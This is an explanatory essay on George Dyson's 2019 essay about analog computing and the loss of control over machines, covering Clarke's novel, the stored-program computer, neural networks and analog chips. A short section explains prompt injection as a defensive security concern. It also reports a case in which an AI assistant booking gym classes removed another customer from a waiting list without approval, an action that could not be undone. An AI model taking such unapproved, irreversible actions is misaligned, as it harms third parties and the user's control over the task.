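# George Dyson's "Childhood's End" (2019): Analog Computing and the Control of Machines

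## What does the essay argue, and why is it named after a science fiction novel?

*Childhood's End*, by George Dyson, is an essay of about 1,250 words on who or what controls computers and their users. It appeared on 1 January 2019 on Edge, a website that the literary agent John Brockman founded for essays and discussions by scientists and other thinkers. Dyson argues that the digital revolution at first put programmers in charge of machines, but that control is now passing to large computer networks that nobody programs as a whole. He calls this new stage an analog revolution. The title comes from a 1953 novel by the British science fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke, in which seemingly kind aliens take over the Earth.

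Dyson is an independent historian of technology whose books include *Darwin Among the Machines* (1997), on machines and evolution, and *Turing's Cathedral* (2012), on the building of an early computer in Princeton after the Second World War. His parents were the physicist Freeman Dyson and the mathematician Verena Huber-Dyson. According to Edge's note on him, he never finished high school, and he has spent much of his life designing and building kayaks.

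### The argument

Dyson dates the start of the digital revolution to the stored-program computer, which keeps its instructions and data as numbers in the same rewritable memory. This let numbers do things as well as mean things, and Dyson writes that "numbers that do things now rule the world". He then asks who rules the machines.

At first, programmers controlled the machines because they wrote the instructions the machines followed. But computers multiplied until people could no longer write instructions fast enough to keep up with them. Programs began to copy themselves, and machines began to supply instructions to other machines. A small number of people and companies helped bring this about, and some of them became the richest and most powerful in the world.

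Dyson introduces the essay's central claim with the sentence "Then something changed." The world has more code than ever, he writes, but it is hard to find anyone with "their hands on the wheel". Most people, most of the time, follow instructions from computers. He takes this to mean that the digital revolution has come full circle and that an analog one has begun. By analog he means computing with continuous quantities, in a system whose behaviour depends on how its parts connect rather than on a written program.

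He divides the digital revolution into five stages:

1. Engineers built the first fully electronic stored-program computers out of war-surplus vacuum tubes, which were analog components.
2. Large central mainframes followed.
3. The microprocessor made the personal computer possible.
4. The Internet arrived.
5. "Fully-metazoan codes" spread across mobile devices. Metazoa are many-celled animals. Dyson does not explain the term, but he seems to mean programs that work together as the cells of a body do.

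Dyson models his forecast on the first stage. In the 1940s engineers built digital computers from analog parts, and he predicts that in the next revolution digital parts will come together as analog computers. He writes in one paragraph that this revolution "has begun" but in others treats it as still to come. He finds a precedent in biology. Nature, he writes, uses digital code to store and copy genes but relies on analog computing for intelligence and control.

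Dyson gives three present-day examples: a search engine, a live traffic map and a social network. Each began as a model of something and has since become the thing it modelled. Drivers who follow the traffic map are also the traffic it shows, so the map directs them without anyone controlling the map. He adds that economies have long worked as hybrid analog/digital networks, but their information used to travel at the speed of gold and silver and now travels at the speed of light. He worries most about these powers spreading beyond the few companies that first harnessed them. He concludes that nature's response to people who hoped to control it with programmable machines is "to allow us to build machines whose nature is beyond programmable ...".

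Dyson names no company and cites no study or figure, so the reader has only his examples and reasoning to judge. He describes two reversals. People who used to instruct computers now take instructions from them, and digital parts now form analog wholes. Dyson writes as though the first were a sign of the second, but a person can also take instructions from a conventional program. A driver who turns left on a navigation app's instruction may be following an ordinary algorithm that somebody wrote and somebody owns. To support the claim of an analog revolution, the examples have to show behaviour that no programmer specified.

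### Clarke's novel and the title

Dyson discusses the novel in two sentences. He calls it Clarke's masterpiece and says that it chronicles the arrival of "benevolent Overlords" who bring many of the conveniences that "the Keepers of the Internet" now deliver. He then adds, "It does not end well," but anyone who has not read the book will miss how badly it ends.

Clarke's story opens in the late twentieth century, with the United States and the Soviet Union racing each other into space. Alien ships appear above the world's main cities, and their crews, the Overlords, announce that they are taking charge of international affairs. They mostly let people carry on as before, and for fifty years they refuse to show themselves. When they do, they look like the devils of Christian folklore, with horns, wings and barbed tails.

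By then few people mind. War, poverty and disease have nearly disappeared. Robot factories produce so many goods that "all the ordinary necessities of life were virtually free", a line Cox-Strong quotes in *Utopian Wasteland*, a study of the novel's supposed golden age. People work for luxuries or not at all. Creative art has nearly died out along with conflict, and hardly anyone does original science because the Overlords have probably found the answers already.

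Then human children develop clairvoyance and the power to move objects with their minds. Karellen, the Overlord who supervises the Earth, explains that his people serve the Overmind, a vast intelligence without a body that has absorbed many other species. They came to keep humanity from destroying itself until its children were ready to join the Overmind. The children merge into a single mind that no adult can reach. No more children are born, and many of the parents kill themselves. Jan Rodricks, who had stowed away on an Overlord ship, comes home to find himself the last human alive. He stays to broadcast a description as the children consume the planet and leave.

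Dyson takes the benefactors, their conveniences and the bad ending from the novel. He leaves out the children and the Overmind, and he never says who the Keepers of the Internet are. The details match only roughly, since search engines don't provide the free factory goods of the novel. The bargain is a closer match. Early in the novel, the Secretary-General of the United Nations asks an opponent of the Overlords whether he can deny that they have brought security, peace and prosperity. The man concedes the point and answers, in Cox-Strong's version of the exchange, "But they have taken our liberty." Dyson's complaint that individual agency is "on the wane" describes a similar trade, in which people gave something up for comforts they do not want to return.

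Dyson's use of "benevolent" is questionable, unless he meant it ironically, which his next sentence makes quite possible. Samuelson (1973) grants that the Overlords' dictatorship is "benevolent and discreet" but notes that they repeatedly deceive humans about their appearance and their mission. Cox-Strong is harsher and treats the golden age as a wasteland preceding the catastrophe, because its comfort hides from people that they have no future.

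The novel also contains a closer parallel to Dyson's argument, which he does not draw. The Overlords serve the Overmind, a power they do not understand and can never become part of. Karellen says that "it sent us here to do its bidding", and Samuelson notes that the Overlords eventually admit the irony of their name, which humans invented for them. If the Internet companies are the Overlords, this is close to the situation Dyson describes, where the firms that profit most from the new networks do not direct them. The comparison fails because Karellen believes that the Overmind is trying to grow and to extend its awareness, while Dyson's traffic map has no aim of its own. Clarke's humans also had no part in making the power that ends them, whereas the people in the essay build theirs.

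### Dyson's related writings

Dyson had published the central idea four years earlier, when Edge asked its contributors what they thought about machines that think. In *Analog...The Revolution That Dares Not Speak Its Name*, Dyson (2015) replied that no single deterministic machine would ever think as people do, but that a network of such machines might. He wrote that an analog revolution was already under way, and the phrase in his title reappears in the 2019 essay as "None dare speak its name." The 2019 essay added the history of programmers losing control, the companies growing rich and the reference to Clarke.

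Six weeks after the New Year's essay, Edge published Dyson's *The Third Law* (2019), a chapter from *Possible Minds*, a collection on AI that Brockman edited. The two pieces share whole passages and the three examples. The chapter adds three laws of artificial intelligence, the last of which is that a system simple enough to understand cannot behave intelligently. It also ends with a stronger claim. Dyson wrote in the January essay that nature lets people build machines they cannot control by programming, but in the chapter he wrote that it lets them build "a machine that controls them instead". He uses biology to argue for the further step from losing control of a machine to being controlled by it, saying that nervous systems are analog computers and that one of the things they learn is to control their surroundings. Since a book chapter takes months to reach print, he may well have written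 the stronger version first.

Dyson's talk *AI That Evolves in the Wild* (2019), which Edge published in August, takes up the essay's warning about powers that "escape into the wild". He told the meeting that a group of people deliberately set out to build digital computers in the 1940s, whereas analog computers are now being built "in a very big way, but nobody's organizing it". Several of the scientists present objected to his use of the word analog. He had introduced himself by saying "I'm not a scientist" and "I tell stories", which suggests that readers should expect little proof from any of these pieces.

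The book *Analogia*, subtitled *The Emergence of Technology Beyond Programmable Control*, followed in August 2020 and places the essay's thesis in a much longer history of four epochs. In the first, people had only the tools they could make by hand; in the second, machines could reproduce other machines; in the third, digital codes began to copy themselves. In the fourth, according to the passage that Lapham's Quarterly quotes in *The World in Time* (2021), humans are "still in the loop but no longer in control". Most of the digital revolution that the essay describes would fall in the third epoch. The book also repeats the essay's last sentence almost word for word, replacing "machines" with "systems", as the extracts in The Marginalian's *Trees, Whales, and Our Digital Future* (2021) show. In the same extracts, Dyson adds that people are wrong to blame "the algorithm" for their loss of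 agency, because no identifiable algorithm is in control any longer.

### Two responses

Nicolás Boullosa wrote about the essay within days. In the excerpt that Edge published as *Analog computing as an antidote to autonomous algorithms* (2019), he says that Dyson goes beyond diagnosis to "an original proposal for a solution: returning cybernetics to its analogue heart". Cybernetics is the study of control and communication in animals and machines. Boullosa also applies the essay's title to the digital revolution, which he thinks has left its own childhood behind.

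The essay offers no remedy, and Dyson never suggests in it that more analog computing would give people back the control they have lost. He writes that for those seeking "true intelligence, autonomy, and control among machines", analog computing "is the place to look", but the autonomy and control in that sentence belong to the machines. David Pescovitz used the line for his headline in Boing Boing's *George Dyson* (2019), where it reads like advice: "look to analog systems for autonomy and intelligence". Dyson's 2015 answer rules out that reading almost entirely, since he wrote there that people should worry less about control by digital computers and be "more worried about being controlled by analog ones".

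Tom Chivers encountered the argument in Dyson's book *Analogia*, which he reviewed for *The Spectator* in *Where will our inventions lead?* Chivers (2020) admired the memoir sections, with their tree house and kayaks, and called the book "compelling and oddly beautiful". He was disappointed by the conclusion, which he found "somewhat generic", another warning that the tools people build to help them may enslave them. He allowed that Dyson might be right, but could not see how the conclusion followed from some 240 pages of historical essays and kayak-building stories. Other reviewers did not raise this objection. Kirkus Reviews credited Dyson with "mighty leaps of prose (but never logic)", and The Marginalian's reviewer counted *Analogia* among the few books she wished she had written.

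The complaint about poor joins applies only to the book, since the essay doesn't discuss kayaks. The charge of being generic partly applies to the essay too. Samuel Butler was already writing about the evolution of machines in 1863, in the article from which Dyson borrowed the title *Darwin Among the Machines*. The essay adds a mechanism to that old fear. It argues that people lose control because networks of digital machines begin to behave as analog computers. Chivers admitted that he never quite saw what the contrast between analog and digital was meant to reveal in the book.

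## What changed when numbers could be instructions?

The digital half of Dyson's contrast depends on the stored-program computer, a 1940s invention which he says removed the distinction between "numbers that mean things and numbers that do things". Numbers that mean things are data, such as a temperature or a price, and numbers that do things are instructions in numerical code. Dyson has in mind the computer that the mathematician John von Neumann and about a dozen engineers built after World War II at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton.

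Earlier machines mostly kept data and instructions physically apart. ENIAC, an electronic computer at the University of Pennsylvania, held its working numbers in vacuum tubes, but operators programmed it by plugging in cables and turning switches. Haigh, Priestley and Rope report in *Reconsidering the Stored-Program Concept* that J. Presper Eckert, one of ENIAC's designers, estimated that the tubes held only 200 decimal digits, while the cables, switches and fixed tables held the equivalent of about 7,000 more. Eckert wanted a large, cheap memory that would hold everything, so that nobody would have to rewire the machine for each new problem.

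### One memory for data and orders

The Princeton machine had 1,024 memory locations, each holding a "word" of 40 bits (zeros or ones), or about 5 kilobytes in total. Dyson notes in *An Artificially Created Universe*, an extract from *Turing's Cathedral*, that a computer now uses more than this to display a single icon. Forty cathode-ray tubes each stored one bit of every word. Dyson compares this to a hotel clerk giving forty guests the same room number on forty different floors. The machine could fetch any word in 24 microseconds.

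In the machine that Burks, Goldstine and von Neumann described in 1946 in *Preliminary discussion of the logical design of an electronic computing instrument*, a word can hold either one number or a pair of 20-bit instructions, which they called orders. The part of the machine that receives the word determines which way it is used. A counter holds the address of the next pair of orders and normally goes up by one after each pair. The control unit carries out whatever word the counter points to. If an order sends that same word to the arithmetic unit instead, the machine adds or multiplies it like any other number.

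For example, suppose the first ten bits of an order give the operation and the last ten give the address it works on. (The operation codes here are invented, and the 1946 plan put the address first.) In the string 0000000101 0000000111, the first half is 5 and the second half is 7. The whole string can be read as the integer 5,127, which is 5 × 1,024 + 7, or as the order "do operation 5 on address 7".

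| The 20 bits | As an integer | As an order |
|---|---|---|
| 0000000101 0000000111 | 5,127 | Do operation 5 on address 7 |
| 0000000101 0000001000 | 5,128 (after adding 1) | Do operation 5 on address 8 |
| 0000000110 0000000111 | 6,151 (after adding 1,024 to the original) | Do operation 6 on address 7 |

When an instruction is stored as a number, the program can add 1 to it to make it refer to the next address. Suppose operation 5 adds the number at the given address to a running total, and a hundred numbers sit in addresses 7 to 106. Instead of writing a hundred separate instructions, the programmer can write one, plus a few more that add 1 to it, check whether the list is finished and jump back to the start. Burks and colleagues thought that the importance of changing addresses in this way "can hardly be overestimated", because a programmer could write a general routine once and let the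 machine fill in the addresses.

The same trick can go wrong. If the loop runs until the order reads "do operation 5 on address 1,023", adding 1 gives 6,144, which is "do operation 6 on address 0". The arithmetic is correct, but the machine now has an order that nobody wrote. In 1946, von Neumann told his US Navy sponsors that the machine's ability to modify its own orders was one thing that made coding difficult.

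### Where the phrase comes from

Dyson had been using the phrase for more than seven years before the essay appeared. The abstract of *Origins of the Digital Universe* (Dyson, 2011), a September lecture on von Neumann's computer, begins, "Some numbers mean things, and some numbers do things." There he credited von Neumann with "making--and breaking--that distinction". His 2012 book mentions only the breaking and credits it to both von Neumann and the British mathematician Alan Turing. The 2019 essay names neither man and treats the break as the start of the digital revolution.

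A review of the book on History News Network neatly paraphrases the idea as "Data could be a noun or a verb", but wrongly says this first happened in Princeton. A small test machine at Manchester University ran a program from its electronic memory on 21 June 1948, and Cambridge University's EDSAC, a full-sized computer, followed in May 1949. Dyson himself writes in the book that von Neumann's Princeton machine was not even the second or third computer. He bases its importance on how widely other builders copied its design.

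### What the historians object to

In *'Stored Program Concept' Considered Harmful*, the computing historian Haigh (2013) makes a more basic complaint about the "stored program concept", arguing that nobody ever properly defined it. His colleague Doron Swade once asked historians and pioneers why the stored program mattered so much. They all agreed that it did, but all gave different reasons. A team at IBM coined the term in 1949 to distinguish a program in electronic memory from one wired into a plugboard. Historians later made it the dividing line between modern computers and everything before them.

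Haigh also points out that the document usually credited with the idea, von Neumann's 1945 report on EDVAC, the planned successor to ENIAC, did not allow programs to rewrite themselves freely. Each word in that design had 32 bits, one of which marked it as code or data. A program could replace a data word completely, but it could change only the address part of an instruction. In the example above, it could have changed address 7 to address 8, but not operation 5 to operation 6.

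This does little to weaken Dyson's sentence, which describes the later Princeton computer. Haigh and colleagues say that von Neumann's own group dropped the restriction when it designed that machine. The 1946 plan has one kind of order that replaces a whole word and another that replaces only an address, so the machine did break the distinction.

Dyson's claim that the digital revolution *began* with this break is harder to defend. The builders of the 1940s wanted computers that were cheaper, more reliable and quick to switch between problems. ENIAC had almost 18,000 vacuum tubes and the Princeton machine about 3,000, and better memory accounted for most of the reduction. In 1948 von Neumann's collaborators converted ENIAC to run programs in the new style, with loops and subroutines, from a memory that the programs could not alter. Much of what made the new computers useful therefore did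 not depend on letting programs rewrite themselves. According to Haigh and colleagues, the builders also said little about Turing's theory, although Dyson treats the Princeton machine as an implementation of that theory.

Programmers also soon moved away from writing programs that altered their own instructions. The Manchester Mark 1 had a special register for stepping through a list, which made such changes unnecessary, and other designers copied it. Programmers have regarded self-modifying code as bad practice for decades. But keeping instructions and data in the same memory remained essential, because to start any program, a computer must first copy it into memory as data and then run it as instructions. Without that, the later events in Dyson's story, where codes copy themselves and machines send instructions to other machines, could hardly have happened. His starting point suits the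 part of the digital revolution that interests him, though it is a poor one for the revolution as a whole.

### Does writing the instructions give control?

This history is the basis for Dyson's premise that "those who wrote the instructions controlled the machines". Control was less simple at first than he says, even in Princeton. According to the book, at 10:38 p.m. on 3 March 1953 the biologist Nils Aall Barricelli filled part of the computer's memory with random numbers, drawn from a shuffled deck of cards, to see whether they would evolve. In *A Universe of Self-Replicating Code*, an Edge interview (Dyson, 2012), Dyson describes them as strings of numbers that could copy themselves and cross-breed, so Barricelli chose the experiment without choosing what developed in it.

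There is also a mathematical limit on what programmers can know about their programs. Turing (1936) proved that no general method can determine, for every computing machine, whether it will ever print a 0. He used this to show that no procedure can decide, for every formula in logic, whether it is provable. For each machine, he constructed a formula that is provable exactly when the machine prints a 0 at some point. A procedure for deciding provability would therefore also determine whether each machine ever prints a 0, which he had proved impossible.

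In a modern version of the argument, suppose that somebody writes a checker, a program that reads the text of any other program and always answers correctly whether it will print a 0. Somebody else can then write a contrary program that runs the checker on its own text, stops without printing anything if the answer is yes, and prints a 0 if the answer is no. The checker is wrong either way, so no such checker can exist. The argument depends on programs also serving as data for other programs, the same double role that the 20 bits played above.

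Turing proved that no single method can determine what every program will do, but he noted that the question can often be settled for particular classes of machine. For example, it is easy to predict what a program will do if it only prints a 1 and stops. The proof also assumes unlimited memory. A computer with 5 kilobytes of memory and no outside input must eventually stop or repeat an earlier state, so in principle one could find out everything it will ever do. In practice, there are too many states to check, because its memory can be in 2 to the power of 40,960 different states, a number with more than 12,000 digits.

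So programmers never had a general way to predict what their instructions would do. They could still test their programs, keep them simple enough to check, and correct the ones that didn't work as intended. This gave them real control, which is still possible for most ordinary software. Dyson's premise holds for such programs as a rule of thumb.

### Numbers that nobody wrote

It fits trained neural networks much less well. People write a fairly short program, and training sets the weights, the numbers that determine how the network behaves. A large network has billions of them. The program multiplies its input by some of the weights, adds up the results, passes the sums through a simple function and repeats this over many layers. During training, it compares its output with the desired output and adjusts each weight slightly to reduce the error.

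A network with a single weight can illustrate the procedure. Its output is the weight times the input, the input is 2, and the desired output is 6. If the weight starts at 1, the output is 2, which is 4 too low. A typical training rule might raise the weight to 1.8, which gives an output of 3.6, and then to 2.28, which gives 4.56. After enough steps, the weight settles very close to 3. The programmer wrote the rule and supplied the example but did not enter the final weight.

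Anyone can see why 3 is the right answer here. But when a network has billions of weights, each adjusted many times on a huge number of examples, nobody can explain what each one is for in the way a programmer can explain the lines of a program. The developers still choose the examples and the training goal, and they can retrain the network if they dislike the result. This gives them influence over its behaviour, though how much control they have in practice is a further question.

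The weights in a neural network also blur Dyson's distinction between data and instructions. In the Princeton machine, a number changed from data to instruction when the control unit fetched it. The processor always uses a weight as data to multiply by, yet changing the weights changes what the system does as thoroughly as rewriting a program would. Dyson does not mention machine learning in the essay, but it is a better example of behaviour that no programmer specified than his traffic map is. Such behaviour does not by itself show that the network is an analog computer, since the multiplying and adding can all be digital.

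### Text that acts as a command

Language models, the trained networks behind chatbots, again mix instructions and data, this time in ordinary language. When a developer instructs a model to summarise a document, the model receives the instruction and the document as one stream of text. If a sentence in the document reads like an instruction, the model may follow it. Security specialists call deliberately exploiting this weakness prompt injection.

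Engineers have dealt with similar confusions before. Telephone networks once carried voices and switching commands on the same channel, so a sound on the line could act as a command. Schneier (2024), in *LLMs’ Data-Control Path Insecurity*, recounts how a new standard in the 1980s fixed this by giving the commands a separate channel. Databases had the same problem, and programmers can now separate a query from its data so that the database never runs the data as a command.

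No such cure exists for language models. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (December 2025), David C, technical director for platforms research at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, wrote that current models "simply do not enforce a security boundary between instructions and data". He expects that training a model to prioritize its developers' instructions, or marking which text is data, will lower the risk. But he thinks there is a good chance that nobody will ever remove it completely, and he advises developers to use conventional software to limit what the whole system can do.

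Von Neumann's engineers could tell exactly when a number in their machine would act as an instruction, because that depended on where the program counter pointed. Developers of language models have no equivalent rule, and anyone whose text reaches the model may in effect be writing some of its instructions. Dyson's premise gives no way to tell which of these writers controls the model.

The risks are greater with AI agents, which use language models to carry out tasks in other software. The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), Australia's cyber security agency, warns in *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) that agents inherit the weaknesses of the models inside them. An agent can also go wrong while following its own user's instructions. That August, ASD (2026) discussed a case in which an AI assistant booking gym classes for its user removed another customer from a waiting list.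 The user had not approved the removal, and the assistant could not undo it.

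## In what sense can networks of digital machines be analog?

Dyson's claim that an analog revolution has begun depends on what he means by analog. He does not dispute that computers, phones and most of the equipment connecting them are digital. But he thinks that when enough of them work together, they form a different kind of computer from the individual machines.

Dyson describes digital computers as handling whole numbers and strings of zeros and ones, following exact rules and treating time as a series of separate steps. Analog computers handle quantities that can take any value in a range, such as a voltage, and they run in continuous time. A digital computer has to correct errors at every step, because one wrong bit can turn an instruction into a different one. An analog computer can tolerate small errors, and Dyson writes that real neural networks even need some noise to work. In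 analog computing, he writes, "complexity resides in topology, not code", where topology means the pattern and strength of the connections.

In *The Third Law*, Dyson gives the example of finding the middle of a road. One way is to measure the width and divide by two, but the answer is only as precise as the ruler's markings. If the marks are a metre apart and the road is 7.3 metres wide, the ruler gives 7 metres and a middle at 3.5. The other way is to stretch a string across the road and fold it in half, which finds the true middle, at 3.65 metres, without using numbers.

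Real string stretches, though, and nobody folds it perfectly, so a ruler marked in millimetres would probably be more accurate. Dyson concedes in the same chapter that "there is no precise distinction between analog and digital computing". He mentions a tree, which responds continuously to its surroundings but also counts the years in rings.

### How digital parts could form an analog whole

A vacuum tube is an analog device. A small voltage controls a much larger flow of electrons through it, and a slight change in the voltage slightly changes the flow, which is why tubes worked well in radio amplifiers. Computer builders in the 1940s used the same tubes as switches. They treated a strong current as one symbol and a weak current as another, and designed their circuits to ignore currents in between.

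Dyson thinks networks of digital machines are now becoming analog at a higher level. "Bits are the new electrons," he writes, meaning that large networks treat bits as a flow in which the rate matters rather than the exact sequence. He compares this to pulse-frequency coding in the brain, where many neurons carry information in how often they fire.

As binary numbers, the strings 1100100010 and 0010110100 are 802 and 180. But each has four ones in ten places, so a system that responds only to the rate of ones will treat both as 0.4. The rate is also harder to damage. If the first bit of the first string flips from 1 to 0, the binary number drops from 802 to 290, but the rate only from 0.4 to 0.3. In a stream of a thousand bits, one flipped bit changes the rate by just 0.001.

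Digital parts can calculate with such rates too. An AND gate outputs a one only when both its inputs are ones. Suppose that ones arrive at random half the time on one input and, independently, 40 percent of the time on the other. The gate will then output a one about 20 percent of the time, which is the product of the two rates (0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2). The answer is approximate, but counting the output for longer makes it more accurate. Engineers have built circuits on this principle, called stochastic computing, since the 1960s, so Dyson's key step is possible.

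It is less clear that the networks in his essay work this way. On a live traffic map, the number of slow phones on a road matters more than the order in which their reports arrive. But each report is a digital message with an exact position and speed, read by an ordinary program, and one wrong bit could place the phone in another town. Dyson does not explain where in such a system the exact sequence stops mattering.

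### Genes and nervous systems

Dyson's main evidence that control belongs to analog systems comes from biology. Genes are long sequences of four chemical units, and cells copy them almost exactly, correcting most errors as they go. Dyson calls the genetic system in every living cell a stored-program computer and says that brains are not. His 2015 answer to Edge suggests a reason for the difference. Evolution benefits from a code in which a single small change can alter an instruction, because natural selection can act on the results over generations. Dyson thinks the same property is "a crippling handicap" for controlling behaviour from one millisecond to the next.

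The division in biology is less clear than this. Most neurons either fire a full pulse or do not fire, which is digital, but the rate and timing of the pulses vary continuously. Cells also regulate their genes partly through chemical concentrations, which is a form of analog control.

Neuroscientists are still working out how much of the brain's computing is analog. In 2026 the Picower Institute, a brain research centre at MIT, announced a theory by Earl Miller and two colleagues that travelling waves of neural activity add and subtract where they meet, and that these analog computations coordinate the brain's circuits much faster than the brain could rewire them. Miller said that his lab still had to look for direct evidence of these computations. If the theory is right, it would support Dyson's view of the brain as an analog computer but weaken the case for his emphasis on topology, because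 the waves would do what the wiring alone cannot.

### What the scientists objected to

In the talk that Edge published in August 2019, Dyson told a meeting of scientists that most of the interesting computing on the Internet was now analog. W. Daniel Hillis, who designed a pioneering parallel supercomputer in the 1980s, asked whether Dyson was making too much of the distinction between continuous and discrete, and Dyson replied that he was "definitely making too much of it."

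Hillis thought using the word "analog" mixed up separate ideas. The word can mean that a machine uses continuous signals, or that its structure resembles what it computes, as a map resembles the land. A machine can have this kind of structure with either continuous or discrete parts. He said it was "yet another issue" whether a machine stores its program separately or has it built into its structure.

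According to *A Survey on Analog Models of Computation* (2018), analog computation was originally named for computing by analogy, and most of the analog machines that people built were hybrids. In *Analog Computation and Representation* (2020), the philosopher Corey Maley argues that the usual view of analog computing as essentially about continuity is "simply wrong". On the website of the British Society for the Philosophy of Science, he describes an analog computer part with rotating hands, like a clock's, that switched between voltages, so its output jumped between separate values. He argues that the machine was still analog because it represented the number six by six volts, whereas a digital computer would use a string of symbols such as 110.

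Maley's account helps Dyson, since it allows a system to be analog without continuous signals. But it also requires some physical quantity, such as a pulse rate, that grows and shrinks with the number it represents. Dyson would have to say what that quantity is in a search engine or a social network.

The physicist Neil Gershenfeld objected that greater analog precision takes more power. He told Dyson that the size of the random fluctuations in any real signal is inversely proportional to the power the system uses, so halving them takes twice the power. He called the pure forms of analog and digital "ridiculous extremes" and thought the interesting questions were about a system's architecture. The roboticist Rodney Brooks agreed that a system's organisation is what matters. This is close to Dyson's point about topology, but Brooks did not think the organisation had to be analog.

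Seth Lloyd, a physicist who works on quantum computing, said that the mathematician Claude Shannon had settled the matter "gloriously in 1946". Shannon actually published the work in 1948. It includes a formula for the most information that a noisy continuous channel can carry almost without error:

C = B log₂(1 + S/N)

C is the capacity in bits per second, B is the range of frequencies the channel carries, in hertz, and S/N is the signal power divided by the noise power. The formula assumes a standard kind of random noise. For a channel 3,000 hertz wide with a signal-to-noise ratio of 1,000, the base-2 logarithm of 1,001 is about 9.97, and multiplying by 3,000 gives a capacity of about 29,900 bits per second.

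The voltage on such a channel could in theory take infinitely many values, but a receiver cannot reliably distinguish two values when their difference is small compared with the noise. Here it can distinguish about 32 levels, so each value carries about 5 bits. A 3,000-hertz channel can carry 6,000 independent values a second, or roughly 30,000 bits a second. Using more power to double the signal-to-noise ratio to 2,000 raises the capacity only to about 32,900 bits a second.

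This undermines another claim Dyson made in the talk, that "the smallest analog system has the full power of the continuum". He reasoned that half a line contains as many points as the whole line. That is true of a mathematical line, but Hillis pointed out that halving a real signal doubles the noise relative to it.

Shannon's formula is about sending messages, however, and does not show that a digital computer can imitate everything an analog system does over time. The science writer Roger Highfield argues in *Digital machines can't even simulate simple chaos faithfully* (2026) that sometimes it cannot. He describes a study by the computational scientist Peter Coveney and two colleagues of a simple procedure. One version takes a number between 0 and 1, doubles it, drops any whole-number part and repeats. Starting from 0.6875, this gives 0.375, 0.75, 0.5 and then 0 forever. In exact arithmetic,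 the sequence from almost any starting point would wander without end. But a computer stores each number with a limited number of binary digits and loses one with every doubling, so its sequence always reaches zero, although extra digits delay this.

A real analog circuit could not follow the true sequence either, since each doubling would also double its errors. Its noise would keep the value changing irregularly, but a programmer can get a similar effect on a digital machine by adding small random numbers. Highfield is writing about whether computers could be conscious, whereas Dyson's argument about control requires only that analog systems can exercise it without a program.

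He defended that narrower claim at the meeting. Dyson told Gershenfeld that nervous systems "don't have the programming" and that people are wrong to insist that there must be an algorithm. Later he said that an analog control system has no program in which somebody could change the result by altering a single bit. This argument is better than the one about infinite lines, because noise is not an objection to it. But it is about programs built into structure, which Hillis had already said was a separate matter from whether signals are continuous. If Dyson means only that the program is built into the structure, a fully digital system could count as analog.

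### Trained networks and Hinton's case for digital

Large language models are a good test, because they are analog in some of these senses and plainly digital in others.

| Meaning of analog | Familiar example | Does a language model on digital chips fit? |
|---|---|---|
| It uses continuous signals | A folded string | No. The chips round every number to a fixed number of bits |
| The rate matters and the sequence does not | A neuron's firing rate | No. Word order matters, and so do the exact bits |
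| Its structure resembles what it represents | A map | Partly. Words with related meanings tend to have similar sets of numbers inside the model |
| Its behaviour is built into its connections | A nervous system | Mostly. The weights determine what it does, though a written program runs them |

"Topology, not code" fits the last row best. In 1983 most AI researchers were trying to make machines reason by manipulating symbols according to rules. The journalist Robert Wright recalls in *I interviewed the ‘Godfather of AI’ in 1983* (2026) that the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton was already arguing for networks whose strength would lie in their patterns of connection. Hinton's approach later won out over the symbolic one, and he shared a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks.

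In *The Third Law*, Dyson described most such networks as simulations of neural networks on digital computers rather than real ones. He expected drones, self-driving cars and phones to create demand for chips whose physical structure is itself a neural network.

Hinton thinks the digital versions have the advantage. In a digital computer the weights are separate from the machine, so a developer can copy them exactly and run the same model on other hardware. Hinton (2023), in *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?*, calls such a model immortal. An analog computer could use far less power by exploiting the quirks of its hardware, but what it learned would work properly only on that hardware and would be lost when that hardware failed. A newer machine could learn by imitating the older one's outputs, which Hinton calls "a slow and painful process".

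Exact copies can also pool what they learn. Suppose two copies of a network train on different data, and the result is that a certain weight should rise by 0.4 in one copy and fall by 0.2 in the other. Both can apply the average, a rise of 0.1, so each benefits from the other's data. This works because the weight does the same job in both copies. In a 2023 interview, WNYC Studios' *Geoffrey Hinton*, Hinton pointed out that people cannot do the same because each person's brain is wired differently. Knowing the strength of every connection in someone else's brain would be no use to him. In the University of Bristol's *Richard Gregory Memorial Lecture* in June 2025, he put the digital advantage in sharing information at "millions of times".

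This is close to the opposite of Dyson's position in 2015, when he wrote that digital computers might eventually think "but only by growing up to become analog computers, first". Language models have improved greatly since then, and they can still be copied exactly. Dyson could answer that their connections already make them analog in the sense he cares about. But these systems are powerful in large part because their weights can be copied and averaged, and that is possible because they are digital.

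### Analog chips

The leading models run on digital chips, mainly Nvidia's graphics processors and the chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves. The research group Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's chips provide over 60 percent of the world's AI computing capacity and that Google's and Amazon's provide much of the rest.

Engineers are also building analog chips for neural networks, mostly to save energy. *3D-NAND-CIM* (Narayanan, Vasilopoulos and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype from IBM and the memory maker Micron that holds about 24 million weights. Each weight is stored as the conductance of memory cells, meaning how easily current flows through them. When the chip applies a voltage to a cell, the current through it equals the voltage times the conductance, so the cell itself multiplies the two. Currents from many cells then join on one wire, which adds them up. A digital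 chip would first have to fetch the weights from memory, which takes a lot of energy.

The team tested the chip with an 11-million-weight network that sorts small pictures into ten categories. The network got 95.96 percent right on the chip, against 96.39 percent in ordinary software. With a hundred categories the gap was wider, at 76.57 percent against 79.8. The chip did the main multiplications and software did the rest. The chip performed up to 4.2 trillion operations a second per watt, and shortening each calculation saved energy but increased the errors. Some earlier analog chips were several times more efficient, but this one is denser, with more than ten times as many weights per square millimetre as any other chip in the team's comparison.

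Even this chip is a hybrid of analog and digital, because Narayanan and colleagues set each weight to one of 16 levels, fed in 8-bit numbers and converted the results back to digital form. It is also small by current AI standards. A model with 100 billion weights would need about 4,000 of these prototypes just to store them.

The AX100, a chip built by the Chinese company Anatrix, is analog in the older sense of resemblance. It represents a matrix equation (a set of linked equations) as an electrical circuit and reads the answer once the circuit settles. In the company's tests this took under 100 nanoseconds, according to Global Times' *Chinese firm unveils world’s first fully integrated analog chip* (2026).

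Analog chips are better suited to running a trained network than to training one. According to *Hardware Acceleration for Neural Networks* (2025), a survey of the field, training is more sensitive to numerical errors and to drift in the analog components because it makes many small changes to the weights. It is still not known whether analog training can work across many kinds of network. One option in the survey is to train networks on conventional chips first and use analog chips mainly to run them.

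## Who does Dyson think is in control, and is he right?

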